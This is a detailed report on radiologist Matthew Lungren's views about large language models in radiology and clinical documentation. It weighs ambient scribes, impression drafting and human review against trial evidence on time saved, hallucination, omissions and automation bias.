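# Matthew Lungren on generative AI and large language models in radiology

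## Who Matthew Lungren is and which tools he talks about

Matthew Lungren is an American pediatric interventional radiologist and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He co-founded Stanford University's center for AI in medical imaging and later became chief scientific officer of Microsoft Health and Life Sciences, a post he no longer holds. Since 2023 he has given interviews, taught courses and co-written articles about generative AI in medicine, which is software that produces new text or images on request. Much of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text in reply to a request. They now write clinical notes, summarize patients' records and draft radiology reports. Lungren has given his views on all of these uses, and on how soon software might report some images without a radiologist looking at them.

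### From chest X-rays to Microsoft

Matthew Lungren is a pediatric interventional radiologist. Interventional radiologists read images and also treat patients, guiding needles and catheters through the body while watching on X-ray or ultrasound. Lungren joined the Stanford faculty in 2014 and led a pediatric interventional service there until 2021, according to his Stanford University faculty profile, *Matthew Lungren*.

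His research began with text. In a July 2023 interview for This Week Health's *TownHall*, a podcast for hospital technology staff, he recalled that population studies took diagnoses from insurance billing codes, which he reckoned were wrong 30 to 40 percent of the time. Radiology reports were better evidence of what patients had, but radiologists write them in free prose. So he took up natural language processing, the use of computers to analyze ordinary language, with the fairly crude methods of the day. His group counted how often scans came back normal to look for medical practices that too readily sent patients to scanners they owned.

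Lungren moved to working with images by chance. In *Real-world healthcare AI development and deployment*, a Microsoft Research podcast interview from April 2025, he recalled going to a Stanford seminar around 2013 or 2014 by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist he did not know, on software that could tell cats from dogs in photographs. He thought medicine could use this. The two started with chest X-rays because they are so common (two to three billion a year worldwide, by his count). Their work led to CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia, and the collaboration grew into the Stanford Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI). Although CheXNet was "narrow" AI, built for one fixed job, it alarmed his colleagues, who had just heard the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton say that medicine should stop training radiologists. At that year's big radiology conference, they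 asked Lungren whether he was coming after their specialty.

Lungren left academia after a sabbatical in 2021, according to an earlier version of Stanford University's *Matthew Lungren*. The Org's *Matthew Lungren M.D., Mph*, a career listing, places him at Amazon Web Services from January to July 2022 and at Microsoft from that July. At Amazon he worked in business development, finding uses and customers for clinical machine learning in the cloud, according to the American College of Radiology's *Innovating Healthcare with AI* (2024). Microsoft had just bought Nuance, whose speech recognition software doctors had used for decades to dictate notes, and Lungren became Nuance's chief medical information officer. He then became chief data science officer and chief scientific officer of Microsoft's health division.

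Lungren had left his Microsoft posts by late 2026. Eon (2026), a health software company whose board he joined in August, described him as Microsoft's former chief scientific officer and, later, AI technical advisor in the office of its chief technology officer. His Stanford profile matches this account, but neither source says when he left, and an undated page of Microsoft's *Matthew Lungren, MD, MPH posts* still lists him as chief scientific officer. He remains an adjunct professor at Stanford, practices part-time at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and advises medical companies.

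### The first encounter with GPT-4

Lungren joined Microsoft a few months before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft had early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and he was among the few people there whose job was to work out what it might mean for medicine.

He began with general questions and found the answers pretty good. He then asked harder questions about his own specialty, the treatment of vascular malformations (abnormal tangles of blood vessels) and rare cancers in children. He told Microsoft Research that there may be three papers on some of those questions, yet the model could still answer them. His own language work at the time used long short-term memory networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and he could not see how the field had advanced from those networks to this model. He slept badly for the first few nights, partly because this puzzled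 him and partly because he could tell almost nobody. He also began steering collaborators away from projects he had been keen on a week earlier, without being able to say why.

The episode is a poor test of the model. Lungren described it more than two years later, without saying which questions he asked or how he checked the answers, and a model trained on the three papers about a rare disease can repeat them without being reliable on a patient who has it. But the episode does explain why he changed direction. He had spent years building models for single tasks, and this general model could answer questions about his subspecialty even though nobody had built it for that.

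### How a radiologist makes a report

A radiology report starts when another doctor orders an examination and gives a reason, such as a cough that will not go away. A technologist takes the images. The radiologist opens them at a workstation, compares them with earlier examinations, and dictates the findings, which describe what the images show, both normal and abnormal. The radiologist then writes the impression, a short conclusion based on the findings. If the findings describe the size and edges of a small nodule in the right lung, the impression might be that the nodule is probably harmless and that the patient should have another scan in some months. Busy doctors often read only the impression. Finally, the radiologist signs the report, taking responsibility for the whole text.

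Radiologists can use a language model at several of these steps. It can summarize the patient's earlier reports before the radiologist looks at the images, write an impression from the findings, and check for omissions before the radiologist signs the report. These tasks use only text. Drafting a report from the images requires a multimodal model, which takes in images or other data as well as text. A radiologist then corrects and signs the draft. In an autonomous read, the report goes out without a radiologist looking at that examination.

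All these uses risk hallucination, in which a model produces a fluent statement that its source, such as an image, a record or a conversation, does not support. For example, an impression might mention a fracture when the findings describe none. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a clinician checks the output before anyone signs it or acts on it. The known weakness of this review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

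Another safeguard is grounding, which bases a model's answer on a given set of documents so that a reader can trace each statement to its source. Lungren explained it to This Week Health with an example from his own reading. He gave a model the research papers he kept falling asleep over at night, asked it for the main points, and then questioned it about methods and limitations. He said an hour or two of this got him as far as two or three days of reading and a long walk.

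How well these tools work in ordinary practice is less settled than the number of publications suggests. Pilot studies were multiplying, but nobody had drawn together the evidence on effectiveness and safety in real radiology departments, which prompted the December 2025 scoping review *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*.

### Three kinds of product under overlapping names

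People who discuss "AI in radiology" often run together products that do different jobs, and Microsoft's brand names make this easy to do.

| Kind of product | What goes in | What comes out | Microsoft's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient documentation | The conversation during a clinic visit | A draft clinical note | DAX, DAX Express, DAX Copilot, Dragon Copilot |
| Text tools in reporting software | Dictated findings, earlier reports | A draft impression, a summary | PowerScribe Smart Impression, prior report summary in Dragon Copilot |
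| Image-to-report models | The images, sometimes with earlier studies | A draft report | AI draft in Dragon Copilot, CXRReportGen |

Ambient documentation is software that records a clinic visit and drafts the note from the conversation. This is harder than transcription because, as Lungren told Microsoft Research, a patient with a sore knee also talks about a cousin's wedding and a sick dog, and the software has to work out which parts belong in the note. Nuance had been trying to build such software since about 2013. Its product DAX (Dragon Ambient eXperience) at first needed a person to turn each transcript into a usable note because the models of the time made too many mistakes. That reliance on a person kept DAX from spreading. In March 2023 Nuance announced DAX Express, in which GPT-4 wrote the draft. DAX Copilot followed, and in 2025 Microsoft made it part of a larger product, Dragon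 Copilot.

This has little to do with reading scans, a distinction the trade press blurred from the start. In *Nuance announces first fully AI-automated clinical documentation tool in healthcare*, Stempniak wrote in a radiology business magazine that the tool would serve "radiologists and other physicians" after each patient visit. A radiologist who interprets images all day has no visits to record, but Lungren does because he performs procedures and sees the patients in clinic. "I'm a proceduralist. I have a clinic," he said in 2023, complaining of evenings spent signing notes and of emails asking whether he had finished them. When he praises DAX Copilot, or says that AI will save time before it saves lives, he has this paperwork in mind.

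The text tools are built into the software that radiologists dictate into. In the United States, that software has mostly been Nuance's PowerScribe 360, which at its peak held 75 to 80 percent of the market for radiology reporting and speech recognition, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health System deploys Rad AI solutions across its network*. Microsoft is now retiring it in favor of the cloud-based PowerScribe One, and competitors such as Rad AI, which sells its own impression writer, are trying to win over the hospitals that have to move. PowerScribe Smart Impression drafts an impression from the findings that the radiologist has dictated. In a company statement carried by Imaging Technology News (2023), users reported saving up to a minute per examination over 30 to 40 cases a day, or at most 40 minutes a day. That estimate is the vendor's summary of what customers said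 and isn't backed by a timed comparison. With this kind of tool, the radiologist has still looked at every image and can check the impression against the findings just above it.

The newest of these products in everyday radiology software are models that draft a report from the images. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that handles plain X-rays and mammograms and can take earlier studies and the clinical context into account. Its developers trained the part that processes images on about six million image-report pairs. It was the only system they compared that passed a simulated version of the British specialist examination for radiologists. Microsoft offers developers a chest X-ray model, CXRReportGen Premium, to adapt to their own needs, and states in *How collaboration advances workflow-native AI* that the model is not a medical device. The same page mentions a hospital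 network that uses a fracture detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. That detector is an older, narrower kind of tool, like CheXNet. It looks for one kind of abnormality, and the radiologist still writes the report.

The name Dragon Copilot now covers all three kinds. Late in 2025 Microsoft extended it to radiologists, at first as a preview, as a companion to PowerScribe One (Yannakopoulos, 2025, *Ushering in the Next Era of Cloud-Native AI Capabilities for Radiology*). The radiology version summarizes earlier reports. Microsoft's *AI draft in Dragon Copilot (radiologists)* describes another feature, AI draft, which uses other companies' models to write a draft from the images; the radiologist can copy parts of it into the report and change them. Dates therefore matter when Lungren mentions the product. When he spoke in May 2025, in Microsoft Research's *Collaborators*,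 of doctors who finish talking with a patient, turn to the computer and find the note ready, he was describing the clinic product, half a year before the radiology one appeared.

### Where his views are on record

Lungren's opinions are scattered across many sources, and most of them are spoken. The fullest early source is the July 2023 interview, which survives as a machine-made transcript with many errors. Two Microsoft podcasts followed in the spring of 2025, the interview on 3 April and *Collaborators*, which he led with a colleague, on 20 May. Health Imaging's *Interpretive AI for medical imaging* reported on a 2023 review he wrote with Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard. They were hopeful about AI in medical imaging but unsure whether radiology in its current form had as bright a future. In November 2023 he co-wrote Microsoft Research's *GPT-4’s potential in shaping the future of radiology*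 (2023). He has also spoken on conference panels and taught online courses, which have reached more than 100,000 learners by Stanford's count. He is thinking aloud in the podcasts, so this report gives the wording of his spoken forecasts less weight than that of a joint article, which presents a view agreed by everyone who signed it.

He also had a commercial interest. He said nearly all of this while working for Microsoft, which sells DAX Copilot, PowerScribe and Dragon Copilot, and in the April 2025 interview he said that 500 institutions were using DAX Copilot. The interviewer was Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Research, who introduced him as a colleague. Lee was not disinterested either, because he had co-written the book whose predictions about GPT-4 he was asking Lungren to judge. *Collaborators* opens with a notice about forward-looking statements, a warning companies give to investors.

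Lungren has been fairly open about his commercial interests. In 2023 he said he was taking off his "commercial interest hat" before advising hospitals to organize their own data so they would not have to depend on outside companies' products. He has a newer interest as a board member of Eon, which sells software that searches radiology reports for incidental findings (abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan) and tracks whether patients get the follow-up they need.

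## The uses he considers ready: saving time before saving lives

When people ask Lungren what generative AI can do in medicine, he answers that it is "going to save time before it saves lives." He said this to Peter Lee in early 2025, in the conversation published as Lee, Lungren and Hain's *Real-world healthcare AI development and deployment—at scale*, and thought it would eventually do both. In May that year, on Microsoft Research's *Collaborators*, he looked three years ahead and guessed that multimodal agents, programs that carry out whole tasks, would save a massive amount of time before they saved many lives.

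Lungren's argument, though he never set it out in steps, is that doctors spend much of the day on things other than patient care, and that most of this work is text. In his view, language models now handle text well enough to draft it, and a clinician reads and signs the draft, so a mistake need not reach the patient.

### Why he starts with paperwork

Lungren told Lee that when he started in medicine in 2003, he would have been shocked to see how much of his 2025 workday was unrelated to patients. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a study that supports his impression. The physicians timed in that study spent 49.2 percent of the office day on electronic records and desk work and 27 percent face to face with patients, then another hour or two on records in the evening. Software could take over only part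 of that 49.2 percent, though, because some desk work is patient care, such as reading old test results before choosing a drug.

Lungren's target is the "undifferentiated heavy lifting" of health care, by which he means big bureaucratic processes that consist largely of text. He says most patient data takes other forms, namely scans, pathology slides and genetic sequences. In early 2025 he put AI for those kinds of data at about the level of GPT-2, a text model from 2019, several generations behind the text models of the time. So paperwork comes first partly because doctors hate it and partly because the models were good at it.

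He was more tentative in 2023, when he told This Week Health that "solvable" was a little strong but that he could see a path for almost any text task.

Clinicians must check a draft before signing it, which takes time and attention. A tool that replaces ten minutes of writing with ten minutes of checking saves no time. Gong and colleagues call this checking the verification burden, and none of the 21 studies they reviewed measured it with a validated instrument. Whether clinicians catch the errors in the drafts they sign is a separate problem.

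### Clinic notes, and the trials that timed them

Lungren considers ambient documentation, which he worked on, the most ready use. He told Lee that a draft note has to satisfy a physician with 20 years of training and a full list of patients. Models before GPT-4 did not meet that standard, so a person had to finish the notes, and every additional visit meant more human work. In July 2023, while the new version was still in a private preview, Lungren told This Week Health that he had perhaps never before seen doctors "teary eyed about a technology."

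Will Guyman, a Microsoft product manager, said on *Collaborators* that Dragon Copilot can save five minutes per patient. He gave no source for the figure, which is not Lungren's own. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, the saving would be an hour and 40 minutes.

The best test of the product itself found a much smaller time saving. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Compared with the control group, physicians given DAX Copilot cut their time per note by 1.7 percent, which is indistinguishable from no change because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 9.4 percent saving to a 5.9 percent increase.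 Nabla users saved 9.5 percent.

These savings are small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the Nabla group's average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial to 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. Five minutes is therefore more than these physicians spent on an average note, even before the trial. The control group, which had no new tool, also got 18 seconds faster, an improvement that would have looked like an effect of the software in a study without a control group.

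Physicians saved time with Nabla even though they used it less than DAX Copilot, which they turned on in only a third of their visits. Low use therefore may not explain DAX Copilot's poorer result. The trial also doesn't establish which product is better. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reported a 7.8 percent difference between the two, which was of borderline statistical significance.

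Physicians given DAX Copilot improved by 2.83 points on a burnout and work environment scale from 10 to 50, and their work exhaustion fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 4. However, they knew which group they were in, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm these secondary results. Physicians reported that both products "occasionally" produced clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event.

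A second randomized trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, had more favorable results. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the software's maker gave no funding. The trial lasted 24 weeks and included 66 clinicians, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, at randomly assigned times. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, and clinicians were less exhausted, though their professional fulfillment did not rise significantly (Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*).

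In the largest comparison, which was not randomized, Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes, as ambient documentation tools are often called. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* adds that they saw half a patient more per week, and that their time on records outside working hours did not differ significantly from other clinicians'. That last result is awkward for Lungren, who had complained about evenings spent signing notes. Clinicians who used the tool in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32 percent of users used it that often.

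Those usage rates matter for interpreting Lungren's adoption figures, because an institution can buy a tool that most of its doctors leave off for most visits. He counted 500 institutions and said that DAX Copilot had produced millions of notes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* reports that UCSF, where Lungren practices, offered AI scribes to 2,018 attending physicians from August 2023 and let them choose when to use the scribes.

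Surveys and software logs can give quite different estimates of the time saved. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, the logs showed that heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In the survey, most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The survey also included lighter users, but one would expect them to save less. So clinicians' estimates from memory deserve less trust than the logs. Savings also vary a lot among doctors. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one DAX Copilot user reported saving 15 minutes a day and another found it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated."

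Simulations also overstate how much time the software saves. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took 36.3 percent of a simulated visit by hand and 11.2 percent with an AI scribe, a far bigger drop than any found in a working clinic. Even so, the simulated visits were not significantly shorter.

EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a 2026 comparison in which notes written by people scored higher than notes written by AI tools. Thirty raters scored the work of 11 AI tools and 18 people on five standard cases, without knowing who or what had written each note.

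The evidence on burnout is more encouraging than the evidence on time saved. Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with ambient documentation, while the pooled saving in documentation time, from two studies, was not significant. They rated their certainty about burnout as low because the participants were volunteers who had adopted the tools early. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-institution study, told Mass General Brigham that the minutes saved probably cannot fully explain the relief. Perhaps typing while a patient talks bothers doctors more than the time it takes. Lungren made a similar point when he told Lee that patients' biggest complaint is that the doctor does not look them in the eye. If so, he picked the right first use, but "saving time" does not quite describe its benefit.

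### From patient summaries to decision support

The order here is based on how Lungren spoke about each use in the spring of 2025. He has never published a ranked list.

A model can also use the note to produce other documents, such as a summary in the patient's own language and at the patient's level of education. Radiology clearly needs this, because patients now read reports that weren't written for them. Stanford HAI's *New large language model helps patients understand their radiology reports* describes RadGPT, which explains the terms in a report. For example, it can explain "mild intrasubstance degeneration" of a meniscus in the knee by saying that the meniscus is a cushion that has gone a little flat but still works. Lungren told Lee that he had also seen models produce referral letters and requests for insurers' approval, and had seen probably a dozen startups building such tools.

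Of the features in the record system made by Epic, the largest US supplier, Lungren was probably most excited about drafted replies to patients' messages. Patients who can easily write to their doctor may send a message instead of making an appointment, so after a day of 20 patients the doctor has an inbox to clear. The software drafts an answer using the patient's record, and the doctor edits and signs it. The doctor doesn't have to write from scratch but still has to read the messages, which Lungren said doctors do partly to make sure nobody is shrugging off chest pain. There is also less evidence for drafted replies than for notes, as Gong and colleagues could pool results only for ambient documentation.

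His favorite example of a time-saving use is preparing for the tumor board, a meeting where specialists decide on a cancer patient's next treatment. Someone first has to put the patient's history in order, often after hours. Lungren told *Collaborators* that his team, thinking as researchers, first wondered what new diagnoses or insights an agent might produce. Clinicians were impressed by a much simpler function, which he conceded "doesn't sound like a really interesting research paper." The agent arranged the notes, scans and other records in a timeline, and clicking any entry led back to the original note.

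The timeline suits his argument well, since much of the preparation needs no medical license and a doctor can check each entry against its source. But he didn't say how much time it saves. His colleague Cameron Runde said that organizing one cancer patient's information can take a couple of hours, but that figure doesn't show how much of that time the timeline would save. In May 2025 Microsoft was offering the agents to developers to build on, so the timeline was less mature than DAX Copilot, which hospitals had already bought.

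Decision support comes last. The software might suggest another diagnosis or check a treatment plan for mistakes. Lungren called this the "jagged edge of innovation," where the models can do more than hospitals know how to use. Researchers in his field had said for years that a human with AI does better than either alone, but he told Lee that studies were not bearing this out very well yet. He was less cautious elsewhere in the same interview, where he counted suggested diagnoses among the things "happening every single day." Both statements can be true, because doctors use AI for some tasks before it is ready for them.

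### Public chatbots and the hospital's own

Many doctors had started with whatever generative AI was on their phones. Lungren told Lee about a survey in which, as he remembered it, about 30 percent of doctors regularly used generative AI in the clinic. A footnote to the transcript corrects the figure to 20 percent. Of those doctors, 28 percent, or about 6 percent of everyone surveyed, used it to list possible diagnoses.

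He worried about privacy, because a doctor who pastes a record into a public chatbot may expose a patient's information by accident. He did not want hospitals to forbid the tools, and he praised those that had set up their own versions under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. He thought New York University was one of the first and that more than 30 institutions had followed. Staff could experiment, and the hospital could see what they used the models for, which he considered a better guide to what to build than asking 15 people for their wish lists. At Stanford, he said, only some of the popular uses matched what the literature would predict.

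This is sensible advice, though it addresses privacy and does not improve accuracy. It also suits his employer, which sells this kind of hosting. For radiologists without a secure version, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) passes on a suggestion from Kim, a radiology author, to practice on published images or a made-up report.

### Impressions and summaries in radiology

Lungren discussed language models in the radiologist's own work on the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* in 2023. In April 2024, on BackTable's *AI in Medicine*, he argued for AI as a tool that leaves clinicians more time for patients and less administration, making the paperwork argument a year before the slogan. *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (Liu, Hyland and colleagues, 2023), a study relevant to generated impressions, tested GPT-4 on seven tasks that use only the text of reports.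 Lungren was one of its 19 authors, 17 of whom were at Microsoft.

GPT-4 imitated radiologists' impressions poorly when given only an instruction. On the MIMIC hospital reports, it scored 22.5 on a measure of word overlap with the originals. The score rose to 46.0 when the researchers showed it impressions from similar reports and let it revise its attempts, close to the best specialized model's 47.1. Liu and colleagues explain that nobody can write a department's style down as rules, so the model has to learn it from examples.

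Overlap in wording is a weak test, because a good impression can use different words. So a radiologist compared GPT-4's impressions with the existing ones:

| Reports | GPT-4 preferred | Equivalent | Human preferred | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from Open-i | 26.3% | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| 40 from MIMIC | 57.5% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 7.5% |

GPT-4 did at least as well as the human version in roughly 70 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects one radiologist's preferences, and that radiologist still preferred the human version more than a quarter of the time. In the paper Lungren signed, a human stays in the loop for any use where safety is at stake.

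It did not measure time savings, which he promises in his slogan. Serapio and colleagues (2024) measured editing time for an open-source model they trained on UCSF reports. Radiologists took an average of 18.3 seconds to edit the model's impressions and 12.2 seconds to edit a specialist's. They also rated the model's impressions slightly lower for clinical accuracy, at 3.56 out of 4 against 3.75. The study did not compare editing with writing an impression from scratch, so the model could still save time. The model's wording also differed more from the radiologists' own at a second hospital, most of all for MRI.

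Style matters a good deal to the radiologists who sign the reports. In ACR's *The Practice of AI*, Kim credits the commercial success of automated impressions to their sounding like the radiologist who uses them. Rad AI (2026), which sells customized impressions, tested this with the Moffitt Cancer Center on 200 CT reports of cancer patients. Radiologists preferred both human and customized impressions to generic AI text. The cancer doctors who receive the reports were more evenly split, so part of the benefit of customization is the radiologist's comfort.

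Summaries also help before the radiologist looks at the scan. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify from a report whether a disease was improving, stable or worsening, with genuine mistakes in 0.4 percent of 1,326 test cases. Summarizing years of earlier reports is harder because it also requires deciding what to leave out. The evidence is better for a related task, writing the reason for a scan from the patient's chart. In UCSF Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology*, 20 radiologists rated the best models' versions as more complete and more factual than the referring clinicians' own.

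The standard to beat was low, since referring clinicians write these lines in a hurry, but what they leave out can matter. Bhayana, a doctor quoted by RSNA, points out that if a request for cancer imaging doesn't mention the original cancer, the radiologist may be less likely to spot its spread.

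## Errors, hallucination and what human review can do

In three conversations that exist as full transcripts, the 2023 interview and the two Microsoft podcasts of 2025, Lungren talks about error rates, bias and drift, which is a model's loss of accuracy as patients or diseases change. He never uses the word "hallucination" in them. In the 2023 interview, This Week Health's *Is Healthcare Ready for the Power of AI?*, he said people forgive mistakes in consumer software but have almost no tolerance for them in critical medical uses.

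Lungren has made few direct statements on the subject elsewhere. He and Justin Norden of Stanford host a podcast on AI in health care. The summary of one episode, Stanford Online's *From Decision Support to Drug Prescriptions*, lists the hallucination rate of GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model, among the topics they discussed with their guest, but doesn't include Lungren's own view. Readers have to infer most of his opinion from his remarks on other topics.

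Some doctors dislike the word "hallucination". AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports an exchange of letters in which one writer preferred "confabulation" and the other agreed that "hallucination" is stigmatizing. Nothing suggests that Lungren chose his words for this reason.

An error rate counts every mistake alike, though some are much easier to notice than others. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person using the device. They warn that a device with fewer serious errors can still leave patients worse off if clinicians are less likely to notice the ones it makes. An error that is harmless at first can also do damage later. If a report wrongly mentions an old rib fracture, nothing may change that day, but the sentence stays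 in the record and could mislead a doctor investigating bone disease years afterward.

### Search engines and grounding

In 2023 Lungren thought the most common mistake with generative AI was to treat it like a search engine, though he was reluctant to call this a mistake and settled on "user error, quote, unquote." A search engine finds existing pages, whereas a language model composes its answer from patterns in its training text. Lungren called such models "knowledge engines" and said that nobody fully understands how they store knowledge. He advised people to treat one like a precocious undergraduate who knows a little about everything and needs several rounds of direction.

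Better questions do not remove the underlying problem, which John Mongan of UCSF explains in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of LLMs in Radiology*, from the Radiological Society of North America. Mongan, who chairs the society's AI committee, says that if 99 out of 100 other patients are similar, a model tends to fill in the blanks with what is plausible. The hundredth patient's scan may matter most, and a skilled user can get the same wrong answer about that patient as a careless one.

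Grounding helps more because the model has to work from documents the reader can open. Lungren mentioned it in 2023 as a pleasant way to get through research papers, not as a cure for errors. The tumor board timeline that Lungren, Carlson and colleagues described in *Healthcare Innovation to Impact* also uses grounding.

How much this reveals depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an old CT report describes a new nodule in the left lung and mild arthritis of the spine, and a model summarizes it for a radiologist:

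- The summary adds an enlarged lymph node. This is an invented finding, and grounding exposes it, because the radiologist follows the link and finds no lymph node in the report.
- The summary leaves out the nodule. Grounding does not expose this omission, because there is no sentence to click on. The radiologist has to read the original report to discover what is missing.
- The summary opens with the arthritis and puts the nodule last. Each statement has a source, so the links all work, but a hurried reader may stop before the part that matters.

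Grounding also can't correct a source that was wrong to begin with.

Omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a language model that rearranged existing radiology reports into standard templates. Resident doctors found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0 percent) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5 percent). The researchers also classified the main error in the 50 X-ray and 50 CT reports with the lowest similarity scores. It was missing text in 63 reports, wrong or misplaced text in 29 and a hallucination in 4, and the other 4 were unclassified. These proportions don't describe the model's work as a whole, because the sample included only the lowest-scoring reports and a missing paragraph may lower a similarity score more than an invented phrase does. They do suggest that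 a reviewer who only checks whether each sentence has a source will miss many errors.

### Which human is in the loop

"Human in the loop" usually means a clinician who checks the software's output, but Lungren has also used it for the hidden worker who finished the notes in the older version of DAX. He wants to stop relying on that work because it "can't scale," as he told Microsoft Research in 2025.

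The 2023 transcript doesn't mark who is speaking, so readers could easily credit Lungren with a stronger position than he took. The host, Brett Oliver, made the remark about the day when "we even take the person out of it." Oliver is a family physician who had been using the older DAX for about six months.

In Lungren's account, the doctor still edits and signs the draft. But the change removes a check, because two people used to go over each note and now only the doctor does, working from text that nobody has cleaned up. Better models may make up for the loss, as Lungren believes, but more now depends on the doctor's review.

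He also cares about having a person who answers to the patient. Oliver asked him whether patients might one day agree to all these algorithms in a general consent form. Lungren said that, as a patient, he wanted to look the person responsible for using the tool in the eye, and to have that person break bad news and answer his questions. He acknowledged that younger people might come to feel differently. Two years later he told Lee that the most educational part of medicine is the first few years of being "the responsible person," when a doctor has no one else to turn to.

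A person can be responsible for an error they had little chance of catching. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with the researcher Michael Bernstein, describes new research suggesting that jurors judge a radiologist's responsibility for a diagnostic error partly by whether the radiologist reviewed the images once or twice when using AI. A hospital's choice of workflow may therefore affect how much blame its radiologists face.

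### Whether doctors and AI do better together

The case for human review often rests on the old claim that AI plus a human is better than either alone. Lungren conceded to Lee in 2025 that research did not yet support this well. He was thinking of comparisons by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft colleague, of physicians alone, physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone. The admission was frank, since Lungren is an executive at Microsoft, which sells its medical software under the name Copilot.

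Other researchers were reaching the same view. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, published that July, Eric Topol of Scripps Research said that several recent studies had not shown the expected synergy, though he thought it was too early for a definitive assessment. His co-author Pranav Rajpurkar, who wrote the 2023 imaging review with Lungren, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the software and sometimes dismiss its correct findings.

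The radiologist and the software can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes, which is the idea behind what *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls diagnostic complementarity. The radiologist must also know whether to trust the software or their own judgment when the two disagree. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine, in *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, that there are ways to arrange this but it is not necessarily easy.

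The evidence undermines the assumption that adding a reviewer always makes a model's output safer. A doctor can correct some of the model's errors and still make the final result worse by overruling it when it was right. The assumption is weakest for diagnosis, where the reviewer may not know the answer either, and stronger for a clinic note, because the doctor was in the room and remembers the conversation.

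In response, Lungren considered giving the software different work, such as acting as a safety net for doctors' decisions and taking over some of the simpler tasks. Unlike a draft, a safety net that comes in after the doctor has decided can't influence the doctor's first look at the case. Lungren admitted that nobody had worked out how the human and the model should interact. Rajpurkar and Topol went further and argued for separate roles.

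### How many errors get past the reviewer

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. In 12 of the 40 cases, the suggestion attributed to AI was deliberately wrong. With wrong suggestions, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

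Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong. The experiment was harsher than normal practice, since few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30 percent of the time. It also tested a single rating, which a reader can accept at a glance, rather than a page of text.

Human advice can also cause this problem. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice made readers less accurate whichever label it carried. Having another AI do the checking may not solve the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference* tested AI agents with false findings and reports that how much they deferred depended on the supposed source.

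A small pilot had more reassuring results for draft reports. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave 20 chest CT scans to one board-certified radiologist and two residents. Each reader corrected a draft for half the scans and filled in a standard template for the rest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports, and the researchers had it insert one to three errors in half of them. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. These averaged 0.27 per report with drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with templates (about 11 in 29), a difference that was not statistically significant. The readers worked faster with drafts.

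These numbers are too small to show that the reviewers were as vigilant with drafts as without them. Acosta and colleagues don't report the most useful figure, which is how many of the inserted errors remained in the signed reports. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether right or wrong, so it drew attention to invented findings but couldn't highlight omitted ones. Four of the seven authors, including Rajpurkar, worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company Rajpurkar co-founded. Even so, their template results show that reports also contain errors when AI isn't used.

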